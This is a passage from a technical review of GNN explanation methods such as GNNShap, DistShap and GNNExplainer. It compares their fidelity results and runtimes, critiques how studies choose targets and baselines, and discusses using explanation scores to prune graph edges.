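The scores can be negative, and Akkas recommends ranking edges by absolute value. This suits a search for influential edges but can fail to preserve a prediction. In example B, edges a, b and c contribute +1, −2 and +2, and the label requires a total above 0. Ranking by absolute value picks b and c, which add up to 0 and so don't preserve the label. Ranking by signed value picks c and a, which add up to 3 and preserve it.

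Akkas tested GNNShap on two-layer GCNs, using the first 100 test nodes of each graph and leaving out nodes with fewer than two candidate edges. Fidelity− is the change in probability after removing the least important 30% of edges, and Fidelity+ is the change after removing the ten most important edges. Each cell below gives GNNShap's result with 10,000 samples, then GNNExplainer's.

| Graph | Average edges per target | Fidelity− | Fidelity+ | Seconds for all targets |
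|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 159 | 0.009 / 0.030 | 0.206 / 0.032 | 6.7 / 96.4 |
| CiteSeer | 25 | 0.020 / 0.079 | 0.167 / 0.100 | 3.6 / 94.5 |
| PubMed | 245 | 0.011 / 0.049 | 0.136 / 0.038 | 5.2 / 95.9 |
| FacebookPage | 858 | 0.015 / 0.039 | 0.175 / 0.033 | 15.3 / 97.0 |
| Reddit | 7,238 | 0.010 / 0.026 | 0.061 / 0.003 | 178.3 / 102.0 |

GNNShap clearly beat GNNExplainer on both scores and was faster on every graph except Reddit. GraphSVX, an earlier Shapley method that scores nodes, often came closest to GNNShap on fidelity+. It scored slightly higher on PubMed, at 0.138, but took 1,282 seconds. SubgraphX was too slow for the comparison, as it needed more than 6,000 seconds for 15 Cora papers with fewer than 50 edges each.

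These results are less informative about minimal subgraphs, because the fidelity− test keeps 70% of the edges. That is about 111 edges for an average target on Cora, far too many for a readable explanation. Akkas also tested smaller subgraphs and found that removing the least important 70% of edges changed the prediction by only about 2% on most graphs. That would still leave about 48 edges for an average target on Cora.

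Removing ten edges also takes away about 1% of an average target's edges on FacebookPage, but 40% on CiteSeer. Some CiteSeer targets have only two edges, so every explainer removes both and gets the same score. This may be one reason why GNNExplainer's scores are closer to GNNShap's on CiteSeer.

The targets on Cora aren't typical either. They have 159 edges on average, compared with Akkas's average of 46 over all test nodes, so the first 100 papers in the test set seem to have unusually large neighbourhoods. On PubMed, the corresponding averages are 245 and 82. Choosing targets at random would avoid this problem.

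### Larger neighbourhoods on ogbn-arxiv and Reddit

Akkas, Devarakonda and Azad (2026), in *Scalable GNN Explanations with Distributed Shapley Values*, introduce DistShap, which extends GNNShap to much larger computation graphs by spreading the work over many GPUs. On ogbn-arxiv and Reddit, they used it to explain a two-layer GCN's predictions for 50 targets whose computation graphs had between 50,000 and 100,000 edges each. GNNShap ran out of memory on these targets.

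Removing DistShap's top ten edges, out of more than 50,000, changed the probability by 0.105 on ogbn-arxiv and 0.099 on Reddit, compared with 0.033 and 0.049 for GNNExplainer's top ten. Removing the 60% of edges that DistShap ranked lowest changed it by only 0.017 on ogbn-arxiv and 0.006 on Reddit, but at least 20,000 edges remained.

DistShap ran on 128 processors and GNNExplainer ran on one. On ogbn-arxiv, DistShap took 129 seconds and GNNExplainer took 61, so DistShap used about 270 times as much processor time. On Reddit, DistShap took 171 seconds and GNNExplainer took 1,092, but DistShap still used about 20 times as much processor time.

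### Why the figures don't form a ranking

| | Onion peeling | RoboGExp | GNNShap | DistShap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model** | GCN | three-layer GCN | two-layer GCN | two-layer GCN |
| **Targets** | number not stated | 20, explained together | first 100 test nodes | 50 with large computation graphs |
| **Explanation** | up to ten subgraphs per target | one subgraph for all targets | ranking of edges | ranking of edges |
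| **Fidelity** | change in probability, combined with sparsity | change in label | absolute change in probability | absolute change in probability |
| **Edges kept for fidelity−** | varies | varies | 70% in the main test | 70% or 40% |
| **Hardware** | one graphics processor | 32 processor cores | one graphics processor | up to 128 graphics processors |
| **Random edges tested** | no | no | no | no |

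RoboGExp's fidelity+ of 0.79 on CiteSeer can't be compared directly with GNNShap's 0.167 on the same graph, because the two scores measure different things. RoboGExp's score is roughly the share of papers whose label changes when a joint explanation is removed, while GNNShap's is the average change in probability when ten edges are removed.

Even studies that use the same formula can disagree. Two studies, one by Akkas and one by Akkas and colleagues, tested GNNExplainer and saliency, a simple gradient method, on Reddit. Both used a two-layer GCN with layers of the same width and removed the 30% of edges with the lowest scores. GNNExplainer did better than saliency in the first study, with a fidelity− of 0.026 against 0.042, but much worse in the second, with 0.126 against 0.006.

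The choice of targets is a likely cause. In the first study, Akkas sampled at most 200 neighbours at the first hop and 50 at the second, so targets had an average of 7,238 edges. Targets in the later study had at least 50,000 edges. GNNExplainer's time per target also rose from about one second to 22 seconds, even though the later study used faster hardware.

Ranking the explainers would require running them all on the same trained model and targets, with the same number of edges and the same method of removing them. None of the four comparisons includes a baseline of randomly chosen edges, so they don't show how much of each fidelity score comes from the explainer and how much from the ease of the task.

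### Thinning a whole graph with explanations

Shin and Shin (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fidelity⁻ for Graph Pruning*, did test random edges, and merged the explanations of single nodes into one thinned graph. They explained a two-layer GAT's prediction for every node and averaged or summed each edge's scores across nodes. They then deleted the lowest-scoring edges in steps of 5% and measured the model's accuracy at each step.

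The table gives each method's average rank over the 20 steps when scores are averaged. There are eight methods, and 1 is best.

| Method | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 4.89 | 1.74 | 6.32 |
| Saliency | 2.58 | 1.89 | 2.21 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.95 | 5.32 | 6.58 |
| Guided backpropagation | 2.16 | 4.42 | 5.16 |
| GNNExplainer | 7.42 | 7.68 | 7.26 |
| PGExplainer | 5.84 | 4.00 | 2.21 |
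| FastDnX | 4.53 | 4.68 | 3.16 |
| Random edges | 6.42 | 5.47 | 3.05 |

Shin and Shin conclude that general methods work better for thinning than those made for graphs (here GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and FastDnX). This conclusion is too broad. Saliency does work better than all three on Cora and CiteSeer, but on PubMed it only ties with PGExplainer. Integrated gradients does best on Cora but worse than random on PubMed. GNNExplainer, however, ranks below random edges on all three graphs.

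The most striking result is on PubMed, where random deletion beats five of the seven methods. Ranks don't show how far apart the accuracies were, so some of these differences may be tiny.

Shin and Shin also found that a good fidelity− score didn't predict success at thinning. On Cora, GNNExplainer and saliency had almost identical scores of about 0.0000002, but their average ranks were 7.42 and 2.58. I would be cautious about these scores because they are supposed to measure the change in the model's logits after deleting half the edges, and a change that small looks more like rounding error than the effect of a real deletion.

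The other study, *Explainable Graph Sparsification with Shapley Values* (Akkas and Azad, 2026), thins graphs with GNNShap. Removing 80% of Cora's edges lowered a GCN's accuracy by less than 2%. The 2025 version reports similar losses for a GAT on Cora and a GCN on PubMed. A GAT on PubMed lost no accuracy when 80% of the edges were removed.

Akkas found that replacing the scores with their absolute values made thinning much less effective, because edges that work against the predicted class then counted as important and stayed in the graph. On CiteSeer with a GCN, all the explainers performed about equally well. The study compares GNNShap with other explainers and with methods that learn which edges to prune, but not with random deletion. This is a serious omission, especially for PubMed, where random deletion performed very well in Shin and Shin's test.

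*Not All Neighbors Matter* (2026) gives another reason to want this baseline. In its experiments, training a GAT on a randomly thinned version of PubMed raised accuracy from 0.730 to 0.780. This differs from deleting edges from a graph after the model is trained, but it shows that good accuracy after thinning doesn't require a careful choice of edges.

### What thinning reveals about single predictions

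Successful thinning provides some evidence about single predictions, because if a paper keeps its predicted class on the thinned graph, whatever remains of its computation graph is a preserving subgraph. Accuracy before and after thinning sets a lower limit on how often this happens. Akkas's GCN classified 81.5% of Cora's test papers correctly on the full graph. Suppose thinning lowered this by two percentage points. Out of 1,000 papers, the model would classify about 815 correctly before thinning and 795 after, so at least 610 would be correct both times and keep their class. As many as 390 could change class, because papers that become correct partly offset those that become wrong.

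The remaining subgraphs must also be small on average. Removing 80% of Cora's edges leaves about 2,111 directed edges for 2,708 papers, so at least 597 papers receive no messages from any neighbour. The model has to classify these papers from their own words, and for any that keep their predicted class, the smallest preserving subgraph is empty.

This limit concerns only whether small preserving subgraphs exist. Finding the smallest one for a particular target still requires a separate search. One could judge the explainer by counting the predictions that stay the same after thinning and comparing that count with the count for randomly thinned graphs.
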